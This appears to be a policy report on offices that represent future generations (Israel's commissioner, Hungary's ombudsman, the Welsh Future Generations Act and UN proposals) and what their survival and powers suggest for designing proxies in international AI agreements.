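Proxies with no legal basis appear to be at greater risk of closure. Among the others, those that rest on an Act of parliament have survived at nearly the same rate as those that rest on an order or a by-law (75% against 73%). With so few cases, one more closure would change the picture. The comparison also slightly understates the protection Acts give, because they more often cover the outspoken bodies that governments want to close. The constitutional group contains only Hungary's ombudsman, which was closed, and the weaker post that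 replaced it, which has survived.

### Israel: a post that nobody filled

Yosef Lapid, a member of the Knesset, proposed a commissioner for future generations in October 2000, and the Knesset passed the law in March 2001. According to the notes to the law, politicians sometimes hope a problem will fall to another government. The notes include the Millennium Bug, the fault that left old software unable to handle the year 2000, as an example of what foresight might have prevented. The only commissioner was Shlomo Shoham, a judge who had been legal adviser to the Knesset's constitution committee.

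The Knesset's *Commission For Future Generations* (2016), written while the office was open, sets out the procedure and the text of the law. The Knesset's secretariat sent Shoham every bill, and he picked those with significant consequences for future generations, in fields including health, education, the economy, science and technology. Committee chairmen then had to invite him to their debates and agree with him on timing that gave him "reasonable time" to collect data and write an assessment. A summary went to the full Knesset with the bill, so every member could read it before voting.

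The law set no limit on reasonable time, so Rose treats the clause as a veto in practice. Enikő Krajnyák, a Hungarian legal scholar, adds that Shoham claimed the right to be heard even when the law gave the Knesset a deadline for its decision. Krajnyák (2023), in *The Role and Activity of the Deputy Commissioner for Fundamental Rights*, concludes that this gave him a strong bargaining position and that he used it.

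Shoham's own account is milder. The Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development's *Knesset Commission for Future Generations* (2017) quotes him as writing that delays risked "drawing antagonism from all sides", so he rarely caused them and did so behind the scenes. Both accounts can be true, because the threat of a delay can work without being carried out.

According to Rose's data, Shoham initiated 166 bills as commissioner, 93 of which became law. That is a high number for an office with four employees, and elsewhere Rose writes of "dozens" of bills that Shoham reviewed or initiated. The law that set up his office gave him the right to assess bills and advise members, but did not list proposing bills among his functions. He presumably worked through members who put their names to the drafts, and the total may include bills that he worked on with others.

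His term ended in 2006, and the Knesset appointed no new commissioner. The law protected him well against dismissal, since the Speaker could remove him only for misconduct, incapacity or a serious conviction, with a committee's agreement and after a hearing. But its timetable for choosing a successor, at least 30 days before the term ended, applied only "if at all possible". The law required the Speaker to appoint a substitute from the office's staff in the meantime, and it named nobody who could step in if the Speaker did nothing.

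By 30 October 2006 Avigdor Yitzhaki, the chairman of the governing coalition, had put forward a bill to abolish the post. The bill is on the agenda in the Knesset's *פרוטוקול מס' 45* (2006), the minutes of a committee meeting held that day. The law stayed in force until 2010, when the Knesset abolished the post. Krajnyák dates the abolition to 2007, which cannot be right, because a committee was still debating another repeal bill in November 2010.

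The Knesset's *פרוטוקול מס' 127* (2010) records the debate of November 2010. Yariv Levin, who chaired the committee, and Moshe Gafni had proposed the bill. Gafni complained that members already had to worry about legal advisers, the State Comptroller and the Supreme Court, and that a commissioner was yet another constraint on elected members. He also pointed out that the Knesset was breaking its own law by leaving the post empty, and he wanted to resolve this by repealing the law.

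Rachel Adatto, of the Kadima party, thought the office had become unnecessary because Knesset members now paid attention to the environment without it. Dov Khenin wanted to keep it with a narrower remit. Gafni and others thought the Knesset's research centre could do the job, but Khenin argued that the centre supplies information and does not take a position. Levin replied that nobody disputed this and that it was the central issue.

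Shoham offered at the same meeting to give up the delay clause, but this does not seem to have helped. Levin's reply suggests the reason was that a commissioner without the clause would still have been an official with views on what the Knesset ought to do. According to the Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development, an unnamed member made the same complaint, that the office had failed to separate providing facts from deciding what is morally good. Members also mentioned the cost, but the office had only four people, so that objection is hard to take seriously.

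Every proxy that does its job will take positions, so a designer cannot remove this objection. The gap in the law is easier to fix. A clause could let the outgoing commissioner stay until a successor takes office, or pass the appointment to a court or an outside body after a fixed number of days.

### Hungary: a merger

The civic group Védegylet campaigned for Hungary to create an ombudsman for future generations, and the lawyer László Sólyom wrote a draft law for the group. Parliament created the post in 2007, when Sólyom was President of the Republic, and elected Sándor Fülöp to a six-year term in 2008. Fülöp ran an independent office with 34 staff, most of them lawyers, alongside the ombudsmen for civil rights, data protection and national minorities.

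Fülöp, known as the "green ombudsman", had a mandate based on the constitutional right to a healthy environment. He could tell a polluter to stop and call on the authorities to act. If their measures did not satisfy him, he could ask a court to ban the activity and make the polluter repair the damage. He could also suspend official decisions that directly endangered the environment, challenge laws in the Constitutional Court, and read companies' trade secrets if he kept them confidential. By Rose's measure, no other proxy has had as much formal power.

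Krajnyák notes that Fülöp seldom used his powers against polluters. Taking them to court was partly the job of the environmental authorities, and an ombudsman who did their work would have been less independent of the government.

In 2011 the governing parties, with their two-thirds majority, adopted a new constitution, the Fundamental Law. On 1 January 2012 it replaced the separate ombudsmen for civil rights, minorities and future generations with one Commissioner for Fundamental Rights, who has a deputy for future generations and another for national minorities. Fülöp had argued beforehand that environmental cases need expertise in fields from traffic to energy, and that an ombudsman inside a hierarchy could not handle them properly.

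Fülöp also challenged the merger in the Constitutional Court. The new Commissioner, who headed the merged office, inherited the case as legal successor to the old offices and decided not to pursue it, so the court rejected it. Fülöp resigned in 2012.

The new constitution mentions future generations far more often than the old one, partly because Fülöp asked for it. The state and everyone else must now preserve natural resources for them. But the same lawmakers weakened the office for future generations, which is a reason to look at the powers an AI agreement gives such an office before reading its preamble.

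The deputy commissioner kept a good part of the job. Parliament still elects the deputy by a two-thirds majority. Krajnyák lists eight tasks in the law, including warning the public of dangers to future generations, joining the Commissioner's inquiries, proposing new laws and monitoring the national strategy on sustainable development. The office's own account, AJBH's *The Role of the Ombudsman*, adds that the deputy may start an intervention in administrative court cases about the environment and see the relevant documents. (AJBH is the Hungarian abbreviation for the Commissioner's office.)

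The office has lost its powers to order polluters to stop and to sue them. The deputy must now persuade the Commissioner to refer a law to the Constitutional Court.

Persuasion has sometimes worked. In 2017 the Constitutional Court relied on a brief from the Commissioner and the deputy when it found that the state could not sell land in protected nature areas without a legal guarantee of their preservation. In 2018 the President of the Republic used the deputy's arguments in a petition against a law that allowed unlimited drilling of wells, and the court found the law unconstitutional. Krajnyák also reports that, as of 2023, the deputies had gained staff and media attention. A deputy with good arguments can achieve a lot, but much less without the agreement of more senior officials.

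The official notes to the new constitution do not explain why the ombudsmen had to merge. Legal writers have since argued that several independent ombudsmen might interpret the same rights differently and conflict with each other, but Rose (2024) reports in *Can we represent future generations in myopic democracies?* that the office closed because of political conflict over its independence and strength. Both may be true, but the merger also included the ombudsmen for civil rights and minorities, so it is doubtful that Fülöp's special powers, which he hardly used, were the main reason.

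### Can governments create strong guardians at all?

Rose's later study discusses an objection from the political philosophers Michael Kates and Karsten Jensen. If politicians are too short-sighted to look after future generations, they are also too short-sighted to create an office that would force them to. Kates compares creating such an office to pulling oneself up by one's bootstraps. On this view, any office that politicians do create will be weak unless conditions are unusually good.

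Rose tested this on eight independent guardians, leaving out an interim Welsh post. He counted a guardian as strong if it was based on an Act of parliament and had at least one hard power. Hungary's ombudsman, Israel's commissioner and the Welsh commissioner qualified. He then looked at five conditions in each country that ought to make long-term reform easier: few governing parties, institutions that were easy to change, economic growth, low unemployment and widespread liberal values.

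Wales met four of the five conditions. Hungary met one, because few parties shared power, and Israel met none. The two strongest guardians therefore arose where they were least likely under the theory. In Israel, one legislator with a good idea seems to have been enough to get the office created.

This refutes the claim that strong guardians are impossible in bad conditions. It does not show how likely they are, because Rose had no list of failed proposals, of which there may be dozens. The objection also partly applies to AI agreements, because a government that rejects "global governance" outright, as the United States did in New Delhi, is unlikely to found an office that could delay its plans.

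### Which ones survive

To compare the guardians, Rose scored their formal powers out of 21. A guardian gets a point for each instrument it has, an extra point if it has any hard power, a point for each stage of policy and each branch of government it can reach, and up to three points for its legal basis.

| Guardian | Score | Hard power | Position at the end of 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary, ombudsman (from 2008) | 19 | Right to sue | Merged into a larger office |
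| Israel, commissioner (from 2001) | 15 | Delay | Closed; not refilled after 2006 |
| Hungary, deputy commissioner (from 2012) | 13 | None | Operating |
| Wales, commissioner (from 2016) | 12 | Duty to respond | Operating |
| Canada, environment commissioner (from 1995) | 11 | None | Operating |
| Malta, guardian (from 2012) | 9 | None | Operating |
| UK, Sustainable Development Commission (from 2000) | 9 | None | Closed in 2011 |
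| France, council for future generations (from 1993) | 6 | None | Closed; not refilled after 1995 |

The guardians that closed were among the strongest and the weakest, and Rose concludes that guardians last longest when they are neither too strong nor too weak and when they and the politicians depend on each other to some degree. The pattern is suggestive, but the evidence for it is thin. One of the three strong guardians has survived, as have three of the five others. If the Knesset had appointed a second commissioner and the office had continued, two of the three strong guardians would have survived, and strong guardians would have lasted slightly more often than the others. Britain's commission closed and Malta's guardian survived, although they have the same score.

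The score is also crude, as Rose acknowledges. The right to run a publicity campaign counts for as much as the right to see undisclosed documents. Belgium's council and a German parliamentary committee both score 10, although only the council can demand reasons from its government.

The claim that very weak proxies close has even weaker support. Rose wrote in his survey that the four lowest-scoring of the 25 proxies had all closed. The lowest three have, but ministers had always meant one of them, the Welsh post, to be temporary. The fourth, a Swiss committee, scored 7, as did four proxies that were still operating in 2022. One of those four is Finland's Committee for the Future, which has run since 1993 with hardly any formal powers.

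Some hard powers may put an office at greater risk of closure than others. The two proxies that could delay laws or sue have closed, while the two that can only demand reasons, in Belgium and Wales, have lasted. This fits the political theorist Jörg Tremmel's argument in *The Four-Branches Model of Government* (2021) that such offices should be able to propose laws rather than delay or prevent them, because that keeps them democratically legitimate. Four cases cannot settle the question, and Belgium's council, unlike the others, includes employers and unions.

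### Other reasons why offices close

Every guardian that closed did so around the time of a change of government. A new government has no stake in its predecessor's creation and often wants savings. Britain's Sustainable Development Commission had 60 staff and no hard power when it closed in 2011, so excessive power cannot explain its closure. Budget cuts were part of the argument for closing it. It had no Act of Parliament behind it, only an agreement with the governments of the United Kingdom, which those governments could change at any time.

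France's council closed for a different reason. Its president, the ocean explorer Jacques Cousteau, resigned in 1995 in protest at the government's decision to test nuclear weapons, and nobody refilled the posts. The decree that created the council stayed in force until 2003.

The members of Malta's guardian also resigned, because their budget was too small to work with, and the government responded with more money and staff. Resignation is one of the few ways even a powerless proxy can put pressure on a government, but it depends on the government being embarrassed by the vacancies, and the French government evidently was not.

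Israel's and Hungary's offices both began with support from several parties but later lost it, so early support has not been enough. Rose thinks continuing support probably helps, since new governments are the ones that close such offices. Public support did not save either office. In Israel it grew only after the office had opened, and in Hungary the campaigners who helped to create the post could not protect it from a two-thirds majority in parliament.

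These explanations overlap. A powerful office makes enemies, enemies wait for a change of government, and a new government can always cite the budget as its reason for closing the office. The record therefore supports a modest form of the trade-off, in which power gives opponents a motive and an election or a lapsed term gives them an opportunity. Designers can limit the opportunity more easily than the motive, by setting terms that run past the next election, naming a default successor and paying for the office from a fund that no single government controls.

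In AI agreements, several signatories could share the funding and appointments, so that a new government in one country could not close the office alone. With only two signatories, as in the US–China channel, this would give little protection, because either could withdraw and take half the budget with it.

An office's influence also matters, not only its survival. Israel's office lasted five years and may have helped to pass dozens of laws, while some councils have issued recommendations for two decades without any power to require governments to respond. If negotiators settle the main thresholds for dangerous models in the next few years, a proxy that could delay them now might do more for people born in 2060 than a weaker one that was still publishing reports in 2045. A weaker, longer-lasting proxy makes more sense if the parties expect to revise the thresholds every year or two, since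 it would need to be there for each revision.

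## What ten years of the Welsh Future Generations Act show

Of the three strong guardians in Rose's study, only the Welsh commissioner's office still exists. It is probably the best documented of the three, because auditors, a parliamentary committee and the commissioners themselves have all assessed the law behind it. The Welsh Parliament (Senedd) passed that law, the Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act, in 2015 after a national consultation called "The Wales We Want", and most of it took effect in April 2016.

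### What public bodies have to do

Minnis (2026), in *The Well-being of Future Generations Act*, counts 55 public bodies with duties under the Act, including the Welsh ministers, local councils, health boards, national parks and the Arts Council of Wales. Each must set "well-being objectives", act to meet them and report its progress every year. The objectives must contribute as much as possible to seven national goals: a prosperous, resilient, healthier, more equal and globally responsible Wales, with cohesive communities and a vibrant culture in which the Welsh language thrives.

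Public bodies must also follow the "sustainable development principle", which means meeting present needs without compromising the ability of future generations to meet theirs. To show that they have done so, they must take account of five "ways of working":

- Long term: balance short-term needs against long-term ones.
- Prevention: consider how to stop problems from starting or getting worse.
- Integration: check how each objective affects the goals and other bodies' objectives.
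- Collaboration: work with anyone who could help.
- Involvement: include people with an interest in the goals, and make sure they reflect the diversity of the area.

A council that wants to close a youth club, for example, should involve the young people who use it and consider what the closure might later cost the police and the health service, but it can still close the club.

Two officials check how well public bodies do this. The first is the Future Generations Commissioner, whom Welsh ministers appoint for seven years after consulting a Senedd committee. Sophie Howe held the post from 2016 to 2023, and Derek Walker will hold it until 2030. Minnis summarises the commissioner's general duty under section 18 of the Act as promoting the sustainable development principle and monitoring and assessing how far public bodies meet their objectives. Promoting the principle involves looking after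 the interests of people not yet born and pressing public bodies to think further ahead. The commissioner can advise, do research and encourage good practice, and must publish a Future Generations Report before each Senedd election. Walker's 2025 report made 50 recommendations.

The second official is the Auditor General for Wales, who examines whether public bodies followed the principle when they set their objectives and took steps to meet them. The fullest evaluation of the Act so far is the Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee's *Fit for the Future?* (2026). Adrian Crompton, the Auditor General, told the committee's inquiry that the Act's wording largely limits his office to examining how bodies set objectives, and that he would like to look more broadly at whether they carry out the Act. His role also overlaps with the commissioner's. The two offices have agreed who does what,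 but Crompton doubted that anyone starting from scratch would design the duties this way.

### One review from start to finish

The commissioner's strongest power, under section 20 of the *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015*, is to formally review how well a public body is safeguarding future generations' ability to meet their needs. In January 2022, Howe began her second review, this time of the Welsh Government, which had appointed her and paid for her office. The table lists the steps, as the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales describes them, beside the legal obligations at each stage.

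| Stage | What happened | What the law required |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | Howe started the review on 31 January 2022, with terms of reference | Nothing; the commissioner chooses whom to review |
| Evidence | Her office read the literature and government documents, and held over 40 sessions with ministers, civil servants and others | The government had to supply relevant information on request, unless another law prohibited it |
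| Report | Howe made one recommendation: publish an improvement plan, with timescales and annual reporting | The commissioner had to publish the report |
| Reply | The government accepted and wrote a Continuous Learning and Improvement Plan | The government had to take all reasonable steps to comply, or publish its reasons for not doing so |
| Afterwards | The two sides meet every three to six months to discuss the plan | No formal follow-up |

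Public bodies must follow a recommendation by default, so a body that did nothing and gave no reasons would break the law. But section 22 lets a body refuse if it "is satisfied that there is good reason", or choose an alternative course of action, so the body itself judges whether its reason is good. If Howe had recommended an end to spending on new roads, ministers could have replied that they had good reason to carry on, and the process under the Act would have ended there. Any further challenge would have had to come from journalists, opposition parties or somebody willing to pay for a judicial review, in which a court decides whether a public body acted lawfully.

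The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales can conduct reviews but, according to the office's website, can't overturn decisions that public bodies have already made or intervene in planning decisions.

Howe's recommendation was easy to accept. When Walker gave evidence to the Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee (2025), its chair, Jenny Rathbone, asked for the headline outcome of the review and found the answer "a bit woolly". Walker replied that the improvement plan contains specific actions. His deputy, Marie Brousseau-Navarro, added that new laws and policies now refer to the Act more often and that the government's team for it has grown. In the Senedd's *WQ98173* (2026), a written answer from March, a minister in the previous government credited the commissioner as a leading factor behind a 2023 duty on socially responsible procurement, the subject of Howe's first review.

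All of this praise comes from people who took part in the reviews. The Institute of Welsh Affairs, a think tank, told the committee that it was unclear whether either review had led to any change.

There were only those two reviews in the first ten years. Howe said that threatening a review was sometimes enough to get a body to act, so the number understates the power's effect. But Walker told the committee he would do one every six months if he had the resources. He had lost five members of staff a couple of years earlier, and each review takes a lot of staff time. He also said he would soon announce a review of his own, which is titled Project Ynni, after the Welsh word for energy (Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, *Section 20 Review*, 2026).

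### What the committee and the Auditor General found

The committee gathered evidence from May to December 2025. It heard witnesses on five days, spoke to nearly 350 members of the public, and took 59 written submissions, mostly from organisations that work with the Act. Its six members came from four parties.

The organisations generally liked the Act but thought progress was slow. Few of the citizens had heard of it. They welcomed its aims once somebody explained them, but said the real test was whether public bodies listened to them, and most felt those bodies did not. One participant said the council listened only "when it's about something minor, like picking benches for a park".

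Rathbone said the committee had looked for people who don't usually come to the Senedd, so their views don't show what percentage of the Welsh public feels ignored. But Walker's office also finds that involving the public is the weakest of the five ways of working, and Anwen Elias of Aberystwyth University told the committee that public bodies had made no changes, or only simple ones, to how they involve people.

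The Auditor General reported separately in April 2025, drawing on his office's examinations of public bodies. He found that the Act was changing conversations, planning and some day-to-day decisions, but that some bodies had given it little or no explicit consideration and it was not driving "the system-wide change that was intended". He singled out the health system, which according to Rathbone takes at least half the Welsh budget.

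The Act has struggled most with prevention. Walker said that when money was short, public bodies often cut the services that stop problems from developing. He therefore recommended that the government ring-fence money for prevention, and the Auditor General suggested other ways of encouraging such spending. The government rejected both proposals. It argued that ring-fencing would reduce public bodies' control over their budgets and that prevention ought to influence all spending, which makes it hard to separate out. The accounting point is fair, but it means nobody can check whether spending on prevention is rising. Apart from the Welsh Government in 2017, no public body has been able to tell the commissioner's office how much it spends on prevention.

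Progress on the objectives is also hard to measure. Public bodies have set nearly 300 objectives and about 2,200 steps for achieving them, with different targets and timescales. Walker thinks the current approach makes it impossible to assess progress, and he wants a common framework for setting and measuring objectives.

The committee concluded that progress was mixed and that "rhetoric around the Act has not matched the change" people see in their lives. The Senedd's press office put it more bluntly in the headline of its announcement, *Landmark Future Generations Act failing to deliver the change it promised*.

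The office's small budget may be one reason for the slow progress. The economist Calvin Jones told the committee that the commissioner has £1.6 million a year to guide a public sector of almost £30 billion. That is about 5p for every £1,000. The Auditor General has not assessed whether the Act is good value for money and thinks that doing so would be difficult, if not impossible.

### The commissioner's own figures

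In the annual report for 2025–26, the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales reports that the office gave expert advice 492 times and that public bodies have accepted or adopted more than half of the recommendations in the 2025 report. The first figure measures how busy the office was, so the second is more useful. According to *Cymru Can*, the Commissioner's briefing for the government elected in 2026, public bodies have adopted 22% of the recommendations and accepted another 30%. Fifty bodies, or 89%, replied, so about six did not.

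The briefing adds that public bodies have "accepted in principle" many more recommendations and are actively working on them. This is generous, because most people would call at least one of these acceptances a refusal. Walker asked public bodies to use one agreed definition of prevention to map their spending. The previous government accepted this in principle, then objected that a single approach might not suit the diversity of public services.

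Some of the other figures also need a closer look. The annual report mentions a 38% increase in the number of public bodies accredited as paying the Real Living Wage, a voluntary rate above the legal minimum. In November 2025 Walker said that 17 bodies were accredited, four of them since he had asked bodies to seek accreditation in April. A 38% increase on the original 13 would be five bodies. Around 80% of respondents to his stakeholder survey said they understood the Act well, but most of the roughly 200 respondents seem to have worked in the public sector.

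The best evidence of the commissioner's influence comes from specific requests. All 13 Public Services Boards, which are local partnerships of councils, health boards, fire services and the environment agency, are now assessing their climate risks, up from only half before the 2025 report. The number of councils in a scheme to serve Welsh vegetables in schools rose from six to 18 after the commissioner's office campaigned and gave practical help. These changes are modest, but they are easy to check and followed action by the commissioner.

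### The M4 relief road

The changes credited to the Act might have happened without it. The hardest case to judge is the M4 relief road, a planned motorway around Newport in south-east Wales. Mark Drakeford, then First Minister, cancelled it in 2019, and supporters of the Act often count this as its biggest success. Sophie Howe, then Future Generations Commissioner, had publicly opposed the road.

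Drakeford gave other reasons. According to the Caerphilly Observer, Jones told the committee that Drakeford thought the road too expensive and took a different view of its environmental costs. Jones wondered whether Drakeford had deliberately avoided mentioning the Act because a refusal based on it would have been open to judicial review.

At least three explanations fit these facts. The cost alone may have been enough to stop the road. The Act may have led Drakeford to give more weight to the environment, although he may have held that view already. Or the Act may have been decisive and he kept quiet about it on legal advice. If Jones's suspicion is right, ministers are least likely to mention the Act when it matters most, so their published reasons will not settle the question.

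More broadly, the Act's effects are hard to isolate because we cannot observe what Wales would have done without it. The politicians who passed it belonged to the party that later cancelled the road, and a government that cares enough about the future to pass such a law may be inclined to cancel motorways anyway. Covid, Brexit and the rising cost of living also disrupted public services during the same decade. Jones finds it difficult to imagine Drakeford's government introducing its default 20mph speed limit without the Act, but that is a judgement about what would have happened otherwise. Several witnesses, including Howe, told the committee that it is hard to prove the Act caused any particular decision.

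Researchers might learn something by comparing the decisions that the eight public bodies brought under the Act in 2024 made before and after that change. The comparison would be imperfect because bodies outside the Act also copy it, and witnesses mentioned universities, a building society and the Football Association of Wales as examples. The previous government had an academic, Adrian Kay, work out how to evaluate the Act, but left its successor to decide whether to go ahead with the evaluation.

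Anyone setting up a new proxy could avoid some of this trouble by requiring better records from the start. If negotiators had to file their draft before receiving the proxy's advice, and explain any later revisions, readers could at least see what changed. Under such a rule, Drakeford's reasons would still have been open to doubt, but readers could have compared them with a dated draft.

### Promoter, champion or regulator

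Many critics told the committee that the Act "lacks teeth". Brousseau-Navarro, who is a lawyer, described three types of commissioner in Wales, with increasing strength:

| Type | What the commissioner does | Welsh example |
|---|---|---|
| Promoter | Encourages and advises public bodies, like a coach | Future Generations Commissioner |
| Champion | Helps a group of people to uphold their rights, and can take up individual cases | Children's Commissioner |
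| Regulator | Sets legal standards, checks whether bodies meet them and imposes consequences | Welsh Language Commissioner |

A champion usually needs a declaration of rights, and Welsh law has none for future generations. A regulator needs standards, and Wales also has a tribunal to hear appeals against the Welsh Language Commissioner's decisions. Moving the Future Generations Commissioner up the table would therefore require legal or institutional changes as well as a new job description.

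Supporters of stronger enforcement point out that nobody has yet used the Act successfully to challenge a public body's decision. Campaigners have tried to use it against planning decisions on fast-food outlets and failed. Citizens can in theory seek judicial review, but Walker calls it difficult and costly. Caer Smyth, a legal academic at Cardiff University, thinks courts could enforce some parts of the Act, such as the duty to take account of the five ways of working. These duties concern procedure, so a court might send a council back to consult the users of the youth club, but it probably wouldn't stop the council from closing it.

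Natural Resources Wales, the Vale of Glamorgan council and the Welsh NHS Confederation were among the bodies that preferred the present system. They feared that stricter enforcement would replace collaboration with box-ticking. They would also be subject to any enforcement, so their view is not surprising. Crompton, who audits them, broadly agreed, as did Howe and Jane Davidson, the former minister who was one of the Act's original proponents, and their agreement carries more weight. Two academics cited Israel as a warning that a commissioner with strong powers may not last. Jane Hutt, the minister responsible at the time, said that the lack of legally enforceable rights was intentional.

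A third position is that the debate over the Act's enforceability misses much of what the Act does. *Hope-bearing legislation*, an academic article on the Act, acknowledges that critics call it merely "aspirational", but proposes also considering its possible constitutional status and its role in giving people hope. This may explain why the Act has admirers around the world, but it is less help to the citizens the committee met, who wanted their rivers cleaned up.

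Much of the disagreement is about why public bodies fall short. Brousseau-Navarro compares applying the Act to learning to swim, which hardly anyone can do from a manual. Coaching would help public bodies that are willing but don't know how, but it wouldn't change the minds of those that know how and would rather spend the money on something else. The Welsh evidence suggests some of both, since public bodies show plenty of goodwill but still put other spending ahead of prevention when budgets are tight.

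An AI agreement would probably have less goodwill to draw on because, unlike Welsh public bodies, AI developers and their governments are in a race with each other. The promoter model might therefore work less well in an AI agreement than it has in Wales.

### Ministers pay for the office that reviews them

The committee worried about the commissioner's funding as well as powers. The Welsh Government sets the commissioner's budget, but not the Auditor General's. Howe said that reviews are expensive and that commissioners depend on ministers to fund them. Commissioners used to build up reserves over several years to pay for a planned review, until a change in accounting rules stopped Walker from holding any. The committee called this "unacceptable" and said that ministers' control of the budget could threaten the commissioner's independence and candour.

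There is also a reasonable case for leaving the budget with ministers. The committee cited no instance of ministers cutting it in retaliation for criticism, and the problem with reserves came from an accounting rule. Working closely with ministers also has benefits. Howe and the First Minister agreed to run the 2022 review collaboratively, and in return ministers and officials gave her evidence. Moving the budget to the Senedd would not remove political influence over it, since a government with a majority there could still decide the outcome.

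The dependence may still affect what a commissioner says. In 2022 Howe found that the Act's place in Welsh policy-making "continues to be world leading". Three years later the Auditor General, whose budget ministers do not control, wrote that the Act was not bringing about the change that Parliament had intended. The two were answering different questions, though, and Howe also criticised the government for applying the Act inconsistently. She also had a reason to stress the Act's successes because her official role included promoting it. A proxy that has to both promote and judge a scheme will have this problem even with an independent budget.

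### Recommendations 7 and 8

The committee made eight recommendations, and two of them would change the commissioner's position.

The committee's Recommendation 7 asks the government to strengthen accountability under the Act and consider letting the commissioner start legal challenges against decisions contrary to the Act's principles and goals. The commissioner could then bring cases that citizens can't afford, but judges would still have no clearer rule to apply. It is hard to imagine a court ruling that a bypass is contrary to "a more prosperous Wales". Howe suggested a narrower power to go to court when a public body fails to do what a section 20 review requires. A judge could decide such a case much more easily, by checking whether the body had followed the recommendation or published its reasons for not doing so.

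In Recommendation 8, the committee said the government should fix the accounting problem in the short term so that the commissioner can save money for reviews. In the longer term, the government should consider transferring the appointment and funding of the commissioner to the Senedd. The committee wanted any change in the law to be complete by early 2029, in time for the next commissioner.

The committee published its report in March 2026, two months before an election. Walker welcomed it in the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *The people of Wales must help shape the next chapter*, particularly its call for a formal review of the Act. A new government led by Plaid Cymru, which favours Welsh independence, then had to respond. By September, Buckland-Jones (2026) was asking on behalf of the charity WWF Cymru, in *What has Plaid Cymru achieved for the environment*, whether the new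 ministers were doing enough.

Plaid Cymru had promised in its manifesto to review the Act and to work with the commissioner so that it delivers "meaningful, measurable change", but did not mention legal challenges or who pays the commissioner. Walker asked the new government for an updated reply to his 2025 recommendations by 1 November 2026. As of early December, ministers do not appear to have announced a decision on recommendation 7 or 8, and both will probably wait for the review. The committee wanted to see draft findings by June 2027.

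A delay would matter more for recommendation 8, because Walker's term ends in 2030. If the law has not changed by then, ministers will choose and fund a successor who could serve until 2037.

The change of government also tests one of Howe's findings. She concluded in 2022 that the Act had succeeded more because of leadership and commitment than because of settled processes. If she was right, new ministers could undo much of that success without repealing anything, simply by being less interested. There is no sign yet that Plaid Cymru wants to do that, but in October 2026 Walker, the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, was still having to insist that the government's transport plans pass a "future generations test".

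### Would it work outside Wales?

The Act binds only public bodies in Wales, not companies or the UK government, which conducts foreign policy for Wales. If Britain copied the Act, the new commissioner could ask British ministers why they had agreed to a clause at an AI summit, but could not ask the Americans or the Chinese. A proxy could question every party only if the agreement itself required each of them to respond.

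Two exceptions in the Welsh Act would cause problems in an AI agreement. A public body may refuse a recommendation if it is satisfied that it has a good reason, and national security would be the obvious one. A body may also withhold information if another law prohibits disclosure. That exception is minor in Wales, but in an AI agreement it could cover most of the test results a proxy would need to see.

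The Act addresses people outside Wales mainly through its goal of a globally responsible Wales, under which public bodies are meant to consider whether what they do for Wales may also contribute to global well-being. A body could arguably meet this requirement by considering the question and then doing nothing for anyone abroad. Walker told the committee that public bodies often pay less attention to this goal than to the others.

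The Act has still given Walker a basis for campaigning. On the day he gave evidence, he was calling for a deforestation-free public sector, meaning that Welsh hospitals and schools would stop buying products whose production destroys forests. Most of the people who would benefit live in other countries and had no part in writing the Act. They did not choose Walker and can't ask him to take up a case, since a promoter has no power to handle individual complaints, so they benefit only if a Welsh official happens to pick their problem.

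AI is one of the areas of focus in Walker's seven-year strategy, and he has called for a pause on all AI data centres in Wales (*Future Generations Commissioner calls for pause on all AI data centres*). He cannot impose a pause because he has no say in individual planning decisions, but the Welsh Government and local councils could act on his advice, since planning is largely a Welsh responsibility.

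A pause on data centres in Wales would affect where companies put their computers, but not what they train on them or whether they release the weights. If a developer moved a project from Newport to Texas, people born in Wales in 2060 would face the same risk from a dangerous model. The Act gives Walker no formal way to influence the companies that train such models or the governments negotiating about them, so he can only campaign on the issue.

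## Taking future generations to the UN and the EU

Welsh law applies only in Wales, so people who want a proxy for future generations everywhere have usually gone to the UN, which has 193 member states. They have been asking for one since 1992. The UN came close to appointing someone in the autumn of 2024 but still has not done so. The EU started much later but has moved faster, making a member of the European Commission responsible for the subject.

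### Malta's guardian and the High Commissioner

Malta's delegation made the first attempt during preparations for the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio, when it proposed a guardian to represent people not yet born before international institutions. The guardian would make no decisions and would only "plead for future generations", to counter the habit of giving future harms less weight than present ones. Malta did not persuade the other governments.

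Before the follow-up summit in 2012, known as Rio+20, youth groups and a coalition called the Alliance for Future Generations asked for a High Commissioner for future generations, like the ones the UN already had for refugees and human rights. An early draft of the summit's final text included a high-level representative for future generations, which the EU strongly supported. Many other governments objected that such an official would threaten national sovereignty, add to the bureaucracy and favour the future too much over the present. The final text left the post out.

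In 2013 the United Nations Secretary-General published a report on options for representing future generations. The strongest was a High Commissioner who could speak up for future people, do research, and advise governments and UN bodies that asked for advice. The office would have no field staff, and governments would send it reports only if they wanted to. Its supporters accepted that it would lack most of the powers of national offices, and it would have none of the hard powers of the Israeli, Hungarian and Welsh offices.

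The alternative was a special envoy "with less of an institutional footprint", who would campaign publicly for a fixed term and report to the General Assembly every year. Supporters of the High Commissioner argued that more limited measures had generally proved ineffective, but governments adopted neither proposal.

*Global Guardians* (2018), a position paper from the Mary Robinson Foundation, a climate-justice charity founded by the former Irish president, counted over 200 UN General Assembly resolutions that recognised the needs of future generations. It found no mechanism that represented them when the UN made decisions. The UN Secretary-General had already found in 2013 that treaties mention future generations mostly in their preambles, and that no binding international instrument specifically commits states to protecting them.

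### What paragraph 32(a) commits anyone to

António Guterres, the Secretary-General since 2017, revived the proposal for an envoy in 2021 and announced in March 2023 that he intended to appoint one. Hale, Chalali and Salinas Leyva (2024) point out in *A Voice and Forum for Future Generations in the United Nations* that he alone has the authority to appoint the envoy. They still urged governments to welcome the decision, if possible in the declaration then under negotiation, and to fund the envoy adequately.

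World leaders adopted that text, the Declaration on Future Generations, at the UN's Summit of the Future in September 2024. It is a non-binding annex to the Pact for the Future, whose other annex, the Global Digital Compact, deals with AI. The declaration defines future generations as "all those generations that do not yet exist", which leaves out today's children. Negotiators had argued over every sentence for months, according to the Stimson Center's *Who Could Be the Special Envoy for Future Generations?* (2024).

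In paragraph 32(a), states "take note of the Secretary-General's proposal to appoint a Special Envoy". In UN drafting, taking note of a proposal means neither approving nor rejecting it, so the paragraph commits them to nothing. Hale and colleagues had hoped that states would welcome the proposal, which would have been stronger wording. The same governments did commit to holding a high-level meeting of the General Assembly in 2028 to review how far countries had carried out the Declaration.

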